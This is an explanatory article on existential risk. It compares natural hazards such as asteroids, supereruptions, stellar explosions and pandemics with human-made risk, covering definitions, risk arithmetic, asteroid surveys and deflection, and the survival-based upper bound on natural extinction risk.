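# Natural and Human-Made Existential Risk: What Nuclear Weapons Changed

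## What is an existential risk, and when is one natural or human-made?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers usually sort these risks by origin. Natural risks come from processes such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Human-made risks, also called anthropogenic risks, come from human activity and technology, and nuclear war is the standard example. Many researchers think that nearly all extinction risk was natural until the mid-twentieth century, and that most of it now comes from human technology.

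The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this view in *Existential Risks* (2002). He wrote that, apart from an impact large enough to destroy the species, there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, and certainly none that anyone could have done something about. He counted the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk. Toby Ord, the philosopher who surveyed these risks in *The Precipice* (2020), also places the turning point at the atomic bomb. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that humans had always lived with natural risks, and that the risks they posed to themselves exceeded the natural ones only with the atomic bomb.

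Claims about past natural risk and present human-made risk need different evidence. Fossils, craters and ash layers are evidence of how dangerous nature has been. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years and have left no comparable record, so a person can accept that natural risk is low without accepting any particular figure for human-made risk. Both claims also depend on how we define "existential" and "natural", and on what kind of number we use to express the risk.

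### What counts as existential

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

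Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later added two qualifications: the extinction must be premature, and the lost potential must be for desirable development. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that "premature" matters because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity in any case, and an extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe that bears on any decision. Ord's *The Precipice*, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that potential.

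The words "potential" and "desirable" bring a good deal of moral judgement into the definition. In his research review *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports the criticism that Bostrom's own idea of a desirable future owes much to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and that most people alive would not share it. This criticism applies more strongly to exotic scenarios than to an asteroid or a nuclear war, since few people would consider a future without people good. Still, some philosophers doubt that extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. Greaves mentions views on which preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and others that stress the harm humans do to animals. Bostrom avoids this dispute in his 2013 paper by counting every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, whether or not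 it is bad all things considered.

Extinction is the plainest case: no humans survive. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous, was about ten kilometres across, and a similar impact today would be an extinction event if it killed everyone. (ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars expect a few populations would pull through.)

An unrecoverable collapse is an existential catastrophe even though some people survive, because humanity permanently loses its potential. In one of Greaves's examples, an all-out nuclear war reduces the population to a remnant living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that one reason recovery might fail is that industrial society has already used up much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore that survivors would need to rebuild. By 2013 he argued that survivors might be expected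 to rebuild eventually, even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would stop them.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but from which humanity may be able to recover. There is no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and another of deaths among 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic, from which humanity recovered, killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

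A single nuclear war could fall into any of these categories, depending on how many people died and how far the survivors recovered. A probability of "nuclear catastrophe" therefore means little unless its author states the outcome. Survivors could not be sure at first which category applied, because only time would show whether the damage was permanent; Greaves makes the same point about a global dictatorship. For any given hazard, the existential risk is at least as large as the extinction risk, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

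A disaster could kill billions of people and still not count as existential. The best-known argument for setting the threshold this high comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people see the biggest difference as the one between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and the 1% who survive the first war could carry civilisation on.

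*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so put planetary-scale violence and mass suffering in a lesser category. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable, and that a world war with conventional weapons would be horrible. This answers the objection to the definition itself, but people who adopt the definition may still pay less attention to disasters that fall below the bar.

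### Where natural risk ends

A natural risk comes from processes that would threaten humans whatever technology they had, while a human-made risk exists only because of something humans do or have built. The usual test for a natural risk is whether our distant ancestors faced it too. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) limit their study of natural extinction to risks that "our predecessors also faced". An asteroid could have hit a world of hunter-gatherers, but they could not have had a nuclear war.

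Disease is hard to classify as a natural or human-made risk because a virus can arise naturally but spread much further through human activity. If a virus had passed from a wild animal to a hunter fifty thousand years ago, it might have killed his band and died out with them. Today, an infected person can carry it to another continent by plane before feeling ill. In 2002, Bostrom listed naturally occurring disease among his extinction scenarios and noted that travel, trade in food and city life had made it easier for a new infection to reach much of the world.

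Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat this as a boundary case and suggest asking how far modern conditions have multiplied the old risk. If modern conditions have tripled it, they account for two thirds of today's risk and nature accounts for one third. By this measure, any hazard that has more than doubled is mostly human-made, even if its origin is natural.

Nobody knows the multiplier, and it may not be above one. Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic* reports on a study, mostly by Oxford academics, which argues that frequent travel keeps exposing communities to low-risk strains and can make deadly outbreaks less severe. This seems to require a milder relative of the pathogen already in circulation, so it would offer little protection against one wholly new to humans. David Manheim's *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018) argues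 more generally that the probability of very large natural pandemics is less certain than the historical record suggests.

Ord solves this by taking pandemics out of the natural category. In a March 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said that everything, including humans, is natural at some level, so he draws the line where it is useful and counts as natural the risks for which humanity's long survival is reassuring evidence. Surviving a danger in the Stone Age is weaker evidence of safety if the danger may have grown in recent centuries. ÓhÉigeartaigh also classes natural pandemics as threats linked to human activity, because contact among people, and between people and their environment, does so much to spread them.

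This is sensible, but if a hazard stops counting as natural as soon as technology may have made it worse, the natural total can never rise, and the classification itself favors the claim that human-made risk dominates to some extent. For extinction, this effect is probably small. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the primary cause of human extinction and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible pathway. For global catastrophes, the effect could be large, as the 1918 influenza pandemic shows.

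### From a yearly risk to a risk per century

Some authors give risks per year and others per century, and the conversion takes one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a hundred such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The chance that the disaster happens at some point in the century is whatever remains:

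1 − (1 − *p*)^100

If the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905, which leaves a risk of about 9.5% a century. Adding up the yearly risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts a century twice if the disaster would have struck twice, and a species can only go extinct once. The error grows with the risk. At 1 in 100 a year, the risk over a century is about 63%, but addition gives 100%. For very small risks the difference is negligible, so 1 in a million a year is effectively 1 in 10,000 a century.

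Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a continuous version, 1 − e^(−*μt*), where *μ* is the extinction rate per year and *t* is the number of years. A rate of 0.001 over 100 years again gives 9.5%. Both formulas assume that the danger is the same every year, but the continuous one still works if the danger varies, as long as *μ* is the average rate over the period. A steady rate is a fair assumption for asteroids but not for nuclear war, which is much more likely in a year of crisis than in a quiet one. A figure for the risk of nuclear war over the coming century is therefore an average over years that haven't happened yet.

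### Bounds, frequencies and subjective probabilities

The literature on existential risk contains three kinds of number, often side by side and in the same units. An upper bound is a level that the true risk probably doesn't exceed, though the risk may be far lower. A frequency is how often a type of event happens, which researchers estimate from past cases. A subjective probability is a person's judgement of how likely something is, given everything they know.

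In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gave a bound, a frequency and a personal estimate. The bound is on the risk from all natural causes together, which he inferred to be less than 1 in 2,000 a century because *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. The frequency is for supervolcanic eruptions, which throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock and have about a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a century. His personal estimate of the chance that such an eruption will cause an existential catastrophe in a century is about 1 in 10,000.

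The 1 in 200 figure is the chance of a supereruption, while the ceiling applies to the chance of extinction from all natural causes, so the first can be ten times the second without contradiction. Ord's two figures imply that he puts the chance of a supereruption causing an existential catastrophe, which is a little broader than extinction, at around 1 in 50. That estimate is a judgement, because no one has observed enough supereruptions to measure it.

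Frequency estimates can also be uncertain. For eruptions in the 1,000-cubic-kilometre class, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a 2004 estimate of one every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of one every 17,000 years, roughly a sixty-five-fold difference.

Of the three, subjective probability is often the only one available for unprecedented events. Bostrom describes it as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on present evidence. In this sense, an empty cave is unsafe to someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. The first atomic test could count as an existential risk in the same sense. Some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and although physicists now know that it could not have, the risk was real given what was known at the time.

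The same reasoning limits how much a very small estimate can reassure us. Suppose, for illustration, that an analysis puts a disaster's chance at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it does. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Bostrom thinks this often happens with rare, poorly understood dangers. Large subjective estimates also need caution. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that Ord's figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that it is reasonable to see some guesswork in them.

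Comparing natural with human-made risk means comparing an upper bound with an estimate. If the estimate of human-made risk is higher than the upper bound on natural risk, that supports the claim that human-made risk is greater, but only as far as one trusts the estimate. We have no comparable upper bound for human-made risk. In the abstract of a talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?*, Ord (2015) said that the fossil record allows a rough upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes, but that it is very difficult to bound the risk from human causes in either direction.

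## Which natural hazards could end humanity, and how has technology changed them?

The natural hazards that researchers most often discuss as threats to the whole species are large asteroid or comet impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, nearby exploding stars and pandemics. An impact or an eruption directly destroys only the region around it. To threaten people on every continent, it has to disrupt something they all depend on, most likely sunlight.

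### How an impact or eruption kills at a distance

Rain clears dust and smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, above most rain clouds, so fine particles that get that high can stay for a year or more while winds carry them around the globe. They reflect or absorb some sunlight before it reaches the ground, so temperatures fall, growing seasons shorten, and harvests fail in places that suffered no direct damage.

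After an eruption, most of the cooling comes from sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. Volcanic ash is heavier and mostly falls out much sooner. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia was far smaller than a supereruption, yet frost and crop failures struck parts of Europe and North America the following summer.

A large impact also throws up dust and sulphur dioxide, and falling debris from the crater starts fires on several continents. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, also list acid rain and heavy-metal poisoning. They write that in some cases the dust alone could darken the sky enough to stop photosynthesis, which would cause a mass extinction. Soot from burning cities could cool the planet in a similar way after a nuclear war. Nobody has observed an impact on this scale, so the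 models rely on substitutes such as past eruptions and nuclear weapons tests, and their results are very uncertain.

Even a terrible famine could fall far short of extinction. If a run of failed harvests killed 90% of the people alive today, about 800 million would remain. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone, in every environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. The chance of extinction from an event is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Geologists and astronomers can estimate the first number, but the second is mostly a matter of judgement.

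### How often each hazard occurs

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected published estimates of how often potentially dangerous events occur, to check their overall limit on natural extinction risk. The table compares their list with figures from more recent sources, including *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026), a paper on telescopes for finding asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth. The last column converts the 2019 interval into a chance per century, except in the first row, which has only the newer figure.

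| Hazard | Average interval in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Figure in a later source | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 140 m or more | not listed | 11,000 years (Nugent and colleagues) | 1 in 110 |
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 500,000 years | 100,000 to 1 million years (*From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*) | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 6 million years | none | 1 in 60,000 |
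| Eruption of 1,000 km³ or more | 1.1 million or 17,000 years | 60,000 to 6 million years for one as large as Toba (ÓhÉigeartaigh) | 1 in 11,000 or 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 20 to 30 million years (ÓhÉigeartaigh) | 1 in 320,000 |
| Supernova | 100 million years | 250 to 500 million years for nearby stellar explosions of either type (ÓhÉigeartaigh) | 1 in 1 million |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | as above | 1 in 1.7 million |
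| Vacuum collapse | more than 1 billion years | none | below 1 in 10 million |

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review appeared in 2025, but its intervals for flood basalts and stellar explosions come from studies published in 2003 and 2011, so they are alternative estimates rather than updates. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and destroys everything in the affected region.

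The intervals are also averages over very long periods. The chance of an impact in the next century does not depend on when the last one happened, so an interval of 500,000 years does not mean that an impact is due 500,000 years after the previous one.

### Asteroids and comets

Nugent and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how often objects of at least 140 metres hit the Earth, an event that nobody has recorded. They generated five million simulated objects with orbits that match a model of the real population, and followed each one for 150 years. Three of them hit the Earth, which works out at 4 chances in a billion per object per year. For the estimated 22,800 real objects of this size, that means about one impact every 11,000 years.

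Three hits is a very small count. Two would have given an interval of about 17,000 years and four about 8,000, and chance could easily produce a bigger difference than that. Two other recent estimates they list are both 25,000 years. Still, estimates for this size have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s, even though astronomers have found thousands more objects. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the undiscovered objects probably follow similar orbits to the known ones, except for objects from other star systems, which surveys may be missing.

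The size an asteroid must be to cause global harm is less certain than how often impacts happen. Nugent and colleagues cite a modelling study that treated objects below 300 metres as too small for global effects. An asteroid of 140 to 200 metres might kill nobody if it fell in the ocean, while one near the top of that range would have a small chance of affecting a million people if it fell on a crowded region. The European Space Agency expects global effects from asteroids above one kilometre (*40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*). But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite researchers who think impacts of around one kilometre are too small to cause a global catastrophe, and estimate that impacts big enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once in 15 million years.

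ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Seth Baum, a risk researcher, argued in 2018 for a much lower threshold of 100 metres. Baum's reason was uncertainty about what people would do after an impact and how well their societies would hold together, which physical models of dust and blast leave out. Impacts above 140 metres are at least 20 times as frequent as impacts above one kilometre, so estimates of the danger depend heavily on how fragile one thinks civilisation is.

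The impacts relevant to extinction involve objects several kilometres across or larger. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary, Ord thinks humanity might survive the impact of a ten-kilometre object, but the risk of extinction would be high. Ord thinks the risk is lower for objects between one and ten kilometres across, but he does not rule out extinction.

Comets are harder to assess than asteroids. Some come from the far edge of the solar system on orbits that take thousands of years or more, so astronomers cannot list them all in advance and may first see one only a year or two before it arrives.

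### Supervolcanoes and the Toba eruption

The two estimates for eruptions above 1,000 cubic kilometres differ so much mainly because researchers treat missing evidence differently. *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004) compiles the largest known eruptions over tens of millions of years. Erosion removes old deposits, burial hides them, and geologists have studied some regions much less than others, so a count of known eruptions will usually be too low. *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on the last 100,000 years, for which the record is better, and uses a statistical model to correct for undiscovered eruptions. However, this shorter period contains very few eruptions above 1,000 cubic kilometres.

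We can test the two figures roughly against that shorter record. Geologists know of at least two eruptions of about this size in the last 100,000 years. Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago, and Taupō, in New Zealand, about 25,000 years ago. If such eruptions happened at random once every 1.1 million years on average, the chance of two or more in 100,000 years would be only about 0.4%. If they happened once every 17,000 years on average, we would expect about six, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 7%. This mismatch is less serious, because some eruptions are probably missing from the record. The shorter interval therefore looks closer to the truth, although the real one may be somewhat longer.

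A higher frequency of supereruptions does not raise the risk of extinction in proportion, because most supereruptions are near the minimum size. The 2018 study also gives a range of one every 60,000 to 6 million years for eruptions as large as Toba, so these could be far rarer. If eruptions of 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, humans have survived about a dozen, and each is some evidence that eruptions of this size seldom come close to killing everyone.

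Toba is the best test available because it was, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the most severe eruption of the past two million years. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose linked it to a bottleneck in the human population, a fall to so few people that it left a mark on their descendants' genes. He hypothesized that a volcanic winter had killed most of the people alive and that the species had barely survived. Living humans are genetically very similar, as one would expect if their ancestors had once been few.

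The archaeological and climate evidence offers little support for this. Sediments from Lake Malawi show no severe volcanic winter in East Africa at the time, and people at sites in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues caution that climate records averaged over decades could miss a few terrible years, and that a population that crashed and recovered quickly might leave no gap in the archaeology.

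The genetic evidence is harder to reconcile with a near-extinction. A volcanic winter severe enough to nearly wipe out humans across Africa and Asia should also have hit the other great apes, which depend on forests and had no fire or clothing. Most of them show no population bottleneck around that date. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans, but the orangutans lived on the same island as the volcano, so the eruption could have devastated them even if its effects elsewhere were mild. Low genetic diversity in humans could also have other causes, such as small groups leaving larger populations to settle new regions.

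ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that Toba probably did not bring humans close to extinction, and reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could. Ord's estimates imply about a 1 in 50 chance that a supereruption would lead to an existential catastrophe. Given those doubts, that figure looks cautious as an estimate of extinction alone. But it also has to cover the possibility that survivors never rebuild, and evidence from the Stone Age is almost irrelevant to that.

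### Flood basalts, exploding stars and disease

Flood basalts are enormous outpourings of lava that last hundreds of thousands of years. They probably played a significant role in three of the five great mass extinctions of the last 500 million years, each of which removed more than 75% of species. No other type of volcanic event has a record nearly as bad. But if flood basalts occur every 20 to 30 million years, there have been around 20 in that time, and most did not coincide with one of the five. Because they are slow, a species with agriculture and industry would have many generations to adapt or move, although nobody can say how well it would do.

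Radiation from a supernova, the explosion of a star, could destroy much of the ozone that protects Earth's surface from the Sun's ultraviolet light. A gamma-ray burst, a brief, narrow and extremely powerful beam of radiation that some collapsing stars produce, could do the same. The loss of ozone would harm crops, plankton and animals for years. The danger depends less on the size of the explosion than on its distance and, for a gamma-ray burst, its direction. Researchers have not settled whether humans would survive such an event. The answer hardly affects the total risk, because even if every such event caused human extinction, the risk from supernovae would be about 1 in a million per century on the highest estimate in the table.

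The table has no row for natural pandemics, because there is no comparable series of events from which to calculate an interval. In one of the worst known cases, epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, by an estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, after Europeans brought diseases to which people there had no previous exposure. Conquest accompanied the epidemics, but some people survived, and their descendants are alive today.

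To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. Isolated groups, natural variation in immunity and the tendency of outbreaks to fade as hosts become scarce all make this less likely. Among other species, infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks a pandemic could contribute to human extinction alongside some other disaster.

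### How technology lowers natural risk

Asteroids are the natural hazard that technology has changed most, and nearly all of the improvement so far has come from finding them. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids larger than one kilometre, about 95% of the estimated total, and expected about 50 more. They had found 11,373 larger than 140 metres, about 45% of the estimated total, with about 14,000 still to find. The US Congress had told NASA to find 90% of this second group by 2020.

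Other sources give slightly different percentages because nobody knows exactly how many asteroids there are. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) estimates that 88% of near-Earth asteroids larger than one kilometre have been found, and 38% of those larger than 140 metres. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting that the agency had located about 40% of the roughly 25,000 asteroids larger than 140 metres (The Washington Times, 2026).

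Surveys have cut the estimated risk from large asteroids about twentyfold without changing the path of any. Before the surveys, the only guide was the long-run average of one impact by a kilometre-sized asteroid every 500,000 years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5% and is about 1 in 100,000 over the century, close to Ord's published figure of 1 in 120,000.

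The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how such a probability can change. A survey telescope in Chile found the object, which is about 60 metres wide, on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon identified a possible Earth impact on 22 December 2032. At the end of January 2025 the impact probability passed 1%, and 2024 YR4 became the first asteroid in twenty years to go above level 2 on the Torino scale, which ranks impact threats from 0 to 10 (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notification of a potential impact. The probability later peaked at 3.1%, or 1 in 32, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. Observations in the second half of February then lowered the probability, and astronomers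 ruled out the impact.

The probability rose and then suddenly fell because astronomers were refining their estimate of the orbit, not because they had made an error. Early observations fix an orbit only loosely, so the asteroid's possible positions on the critical date form a long strip, and the Earth takes up a small part of it. As more observations shorten the strip, the Earth takes up a growing share and the probability rises. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops to almost nothing. The 3.1% reflected what astronomers knew at the time about a course that stayed the same throughout.

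For another year, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026, when no telescope on the ground could have seen it, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) shows that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre and will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years. They expect such cases to become more common, because new surveys will discover many small asteroids that fade from view before anyone can determine their orbits precisely.

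Those new surveys will still miss many asteroids. In the simulations of *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026), the new observatory in Chile finds about 80% of asteroids above 140 metres that will hit the Earth, but gives more than a year's warning for only 39%. A year is probably too short to prepare a deflection mission, though it would be enough to evacuate a region.

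The only full test of asteroid deflection took place in September 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The collision shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. According to a study NASA described in 2026, debris flew off the surface and pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, which roughly doubled the effect of the crash. The study also found that the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun had changed by 0.15 seconds.

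DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by 2.6 millimetres per second. Over a year, this adds up to about 80 kilometres. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, the shift can be about three times as large, because changing its speed also changes how long each orbit takes. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a push of this size could need some 25 years to turn a direct hit into a miss, which is why early detection is so important. A heavier or faster spacecraft, or several of them, would reduce the time needed.

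This method would do very little against an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres wide has about 200,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed by about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre per second. Our protection against objects of that size comes almost entirely from knowing where they are. No deflection mission is ready for smaller ones either. The European spacecraft Hera reached Didymos in late 2026 and will help to measure the mass of Dimorphos. This should help researchers predict how other asteroids would respond, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

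Nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption, so the more promising use of technology is to keep people fed afterwards. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014) that people could produce enough food through several years of darkness from sources that need little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on dead wood, some bacteria feed on natural gas, and factories can turn plant fibre into sugar. Such a plan would help after any disaster that blocks sunlight, natural or human-made. But it would have to start within months, before stored food ran out, and it depends on factories, transport and trade continuing to work. No country has tried it at close to the necessary scale. Preventing extinction would require much less than feeding everyone, since a few well-supplied communities would be enough.

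### How technology makes natural hazards worse

The ability to deflect asteroids could become a danger. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that whoever can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. They thought that building a deflection system before anyone had found a threatening asteroid could create a greater risk than the asteroids. Researchers call this the deflection dilemma.

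They worried because near passes, which somebody might turn into hits, are far more common than natural hits. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle reaching out to the Moon has 60 × 60, or 3,600, times the area of the Earth's disc. If a kilometre-sized asteroid hits the Earth every 500,000 years, one should pass closer than the Moon every century or two.

Current technology is nowhere near able to steer an asteroid into the Earth. NASA says DART could not have put Didymos on a collision course with the Earth, and a shift of a few hundred kilometres a year is tiny compared with the distance to the Moon. An asteroid would also make a poor weapon for most purposes. It would take years to arrive, other countries' astronomers could see its orbit change, and a large one would destroy the attacker too. Countries that want to threaten their enemies already have nuclear missiles. The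 remaining risks are that someone who wants mass destruction for its own sake gets control of a much more powerful system, or that a deflection goes wrong. Sagan and Ostro's practical advice still seems sound, because surveys bring most of the benefit and cannot be turned into a weapon.

Modern trade and communications have made some moderate eruptions more costly. Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole, in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021), identified seven places where active volcanoes lie close to important shipping lanes, air routes or undersea cables, among them the Strait of Malacca and the Luzon Strait. They compared the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, with the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, which was far weaker but did more economic damage because its ash closed much of Europe's airspace. Such losses are nowhere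 near an extinction risk, but they matter because moderate eruptions happen far more often than supereruptions, and because a break in trade during a wider food shortage could turn a manageable crisis into a famine.

Solar storms are a clearer case of a hazard that technology created, because nearly all of the harm would come from dependence on the power grid. When a large cloud of charged gas from the Sun hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through long conductors such as power lines. Hunter-gatherers would have noticed only unusually bright auroras. The great storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph networks, and a weaker one in March 1989 shut down Quebec's power grid and left about six million people without electricity for hours. People worry that a bigger storm could ruin many large transformers at once, and replacements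 take months or longer to build. A long blackout over a continent could kill a great many people, but no one has described a convincing way for it to kill everyone.

Travel and crowding may have had a similar effect on disease, which is one reason Manheim doubts the historical record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 on their most optimistic bound, for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year. Such a large increase in extinction risk is hard to believe, since medicine and public health have improved over the same period, but a smaller increase in the chance of a pandemic that kills tens of millions is much more plausible.

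Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, makes the more general objection that surviving past natural hazards tells us little about how such hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Early humans lived in scattered groups that found their own food, whereas most people now depend on farms, ports and power stations. But humanity now numbers about eight billion, spread across every continent, and has food stores and scientific knowledge that no earlier population had. These differences seem to make extinction less likely and a global catastrophe more likely.

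The clearest exception may be an asteroid that people mistake for a weapon. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite Baum's 2018 paper for the possibility that a minor impact could look like a nuclear attack and lead to retaliation. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was only about 20 metres wide, but it released as much energy as a large nuclear warhead, and nobody detected it beforehand. In the Rubin simulations, the observatory finds only about one in ten impactors between 10 and 20 metres wide, and about a quarter of those between 20 and 50 metres, so most explosions of this kind will still come without warning. Military satellites and radar can often tell an asteroid from a missile, and in 2013 no one fired. But if a similar explosion occurred over a capital city during a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders with minutes to decide might retaliate and start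 a war that kills billions, whereas in the Stone Age the same object would have been harmless to almost everyone.

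## What does humanity's long survival show about natural risk?

Estimating natural risk one hazard at a time requires guessing how likely each event is to kill everyone, and it leaves out any hazard that nobody has discovered. The track-record argument avoids both problems by starting from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has lived with every natural hazard, known and unknown, for at least 200,000 years. If the total risk of extinction from these hazards were high, surviving this long would be very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this argument to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

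### From survival to a limit on risk

The calculation assumes that the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, which fits the fossil record of many kinds of animals quite well. If the rate is *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*).

If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 200,000 a year the chance would be 37%, and at 1 in a million it would be 82%. Our survival therefore makes a rate of 1 in 10,000 very hard to believe, but it is consistent with a rate of 1 in a million.

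To separate these cases, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each rate with a very low baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which humans had a 99.8% chance of surviving this long. A rate's relative likelihood is the chance of surviving this long at that rate divided by the chance at the baseline. Because the baseline chance is so close to 1, the relative likelihood is almost equal to e^(−*μt*).

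A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that our survival was ten times less probable at that rate than at the baseline. To find the rate, we set e^(−*μ* × 200,000) equal to 0.1. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *μ* × 200,000 = 2.303, so

*μ* = 2.303 / 200,000 = 0.0000115

This is about 1 in 87,000 a year, or 1 in 870 per century. Every higher rate has a lower relative likelihood, so the figure is an upper bound. A more cautious test rejects only rates that make our survival a million times less probable than the baseline does. This changes the 2.303 to 13.8 and raises the bound to about 1 in 14,000 a year, or 1 in 140 per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are modestly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 a year and nearly certain that it is below 1 in 14,000.

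The probability of a given rate depends on how plausible it seemed beforehand as well as on the evidence, so a relative likelihood of 0.1 does not mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is that high. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a rate of 1 in 14,000 is a thousand times more plausible than the baseline. The evidence counts against that rate by a million to one, so they should end up thinking it a thousand times less plausible than the baseline. If they had started with the same preference for a rate of 1 in 87,000, the evidence would count against it by only ten to one, and they should still think it a hundred times more plausible.

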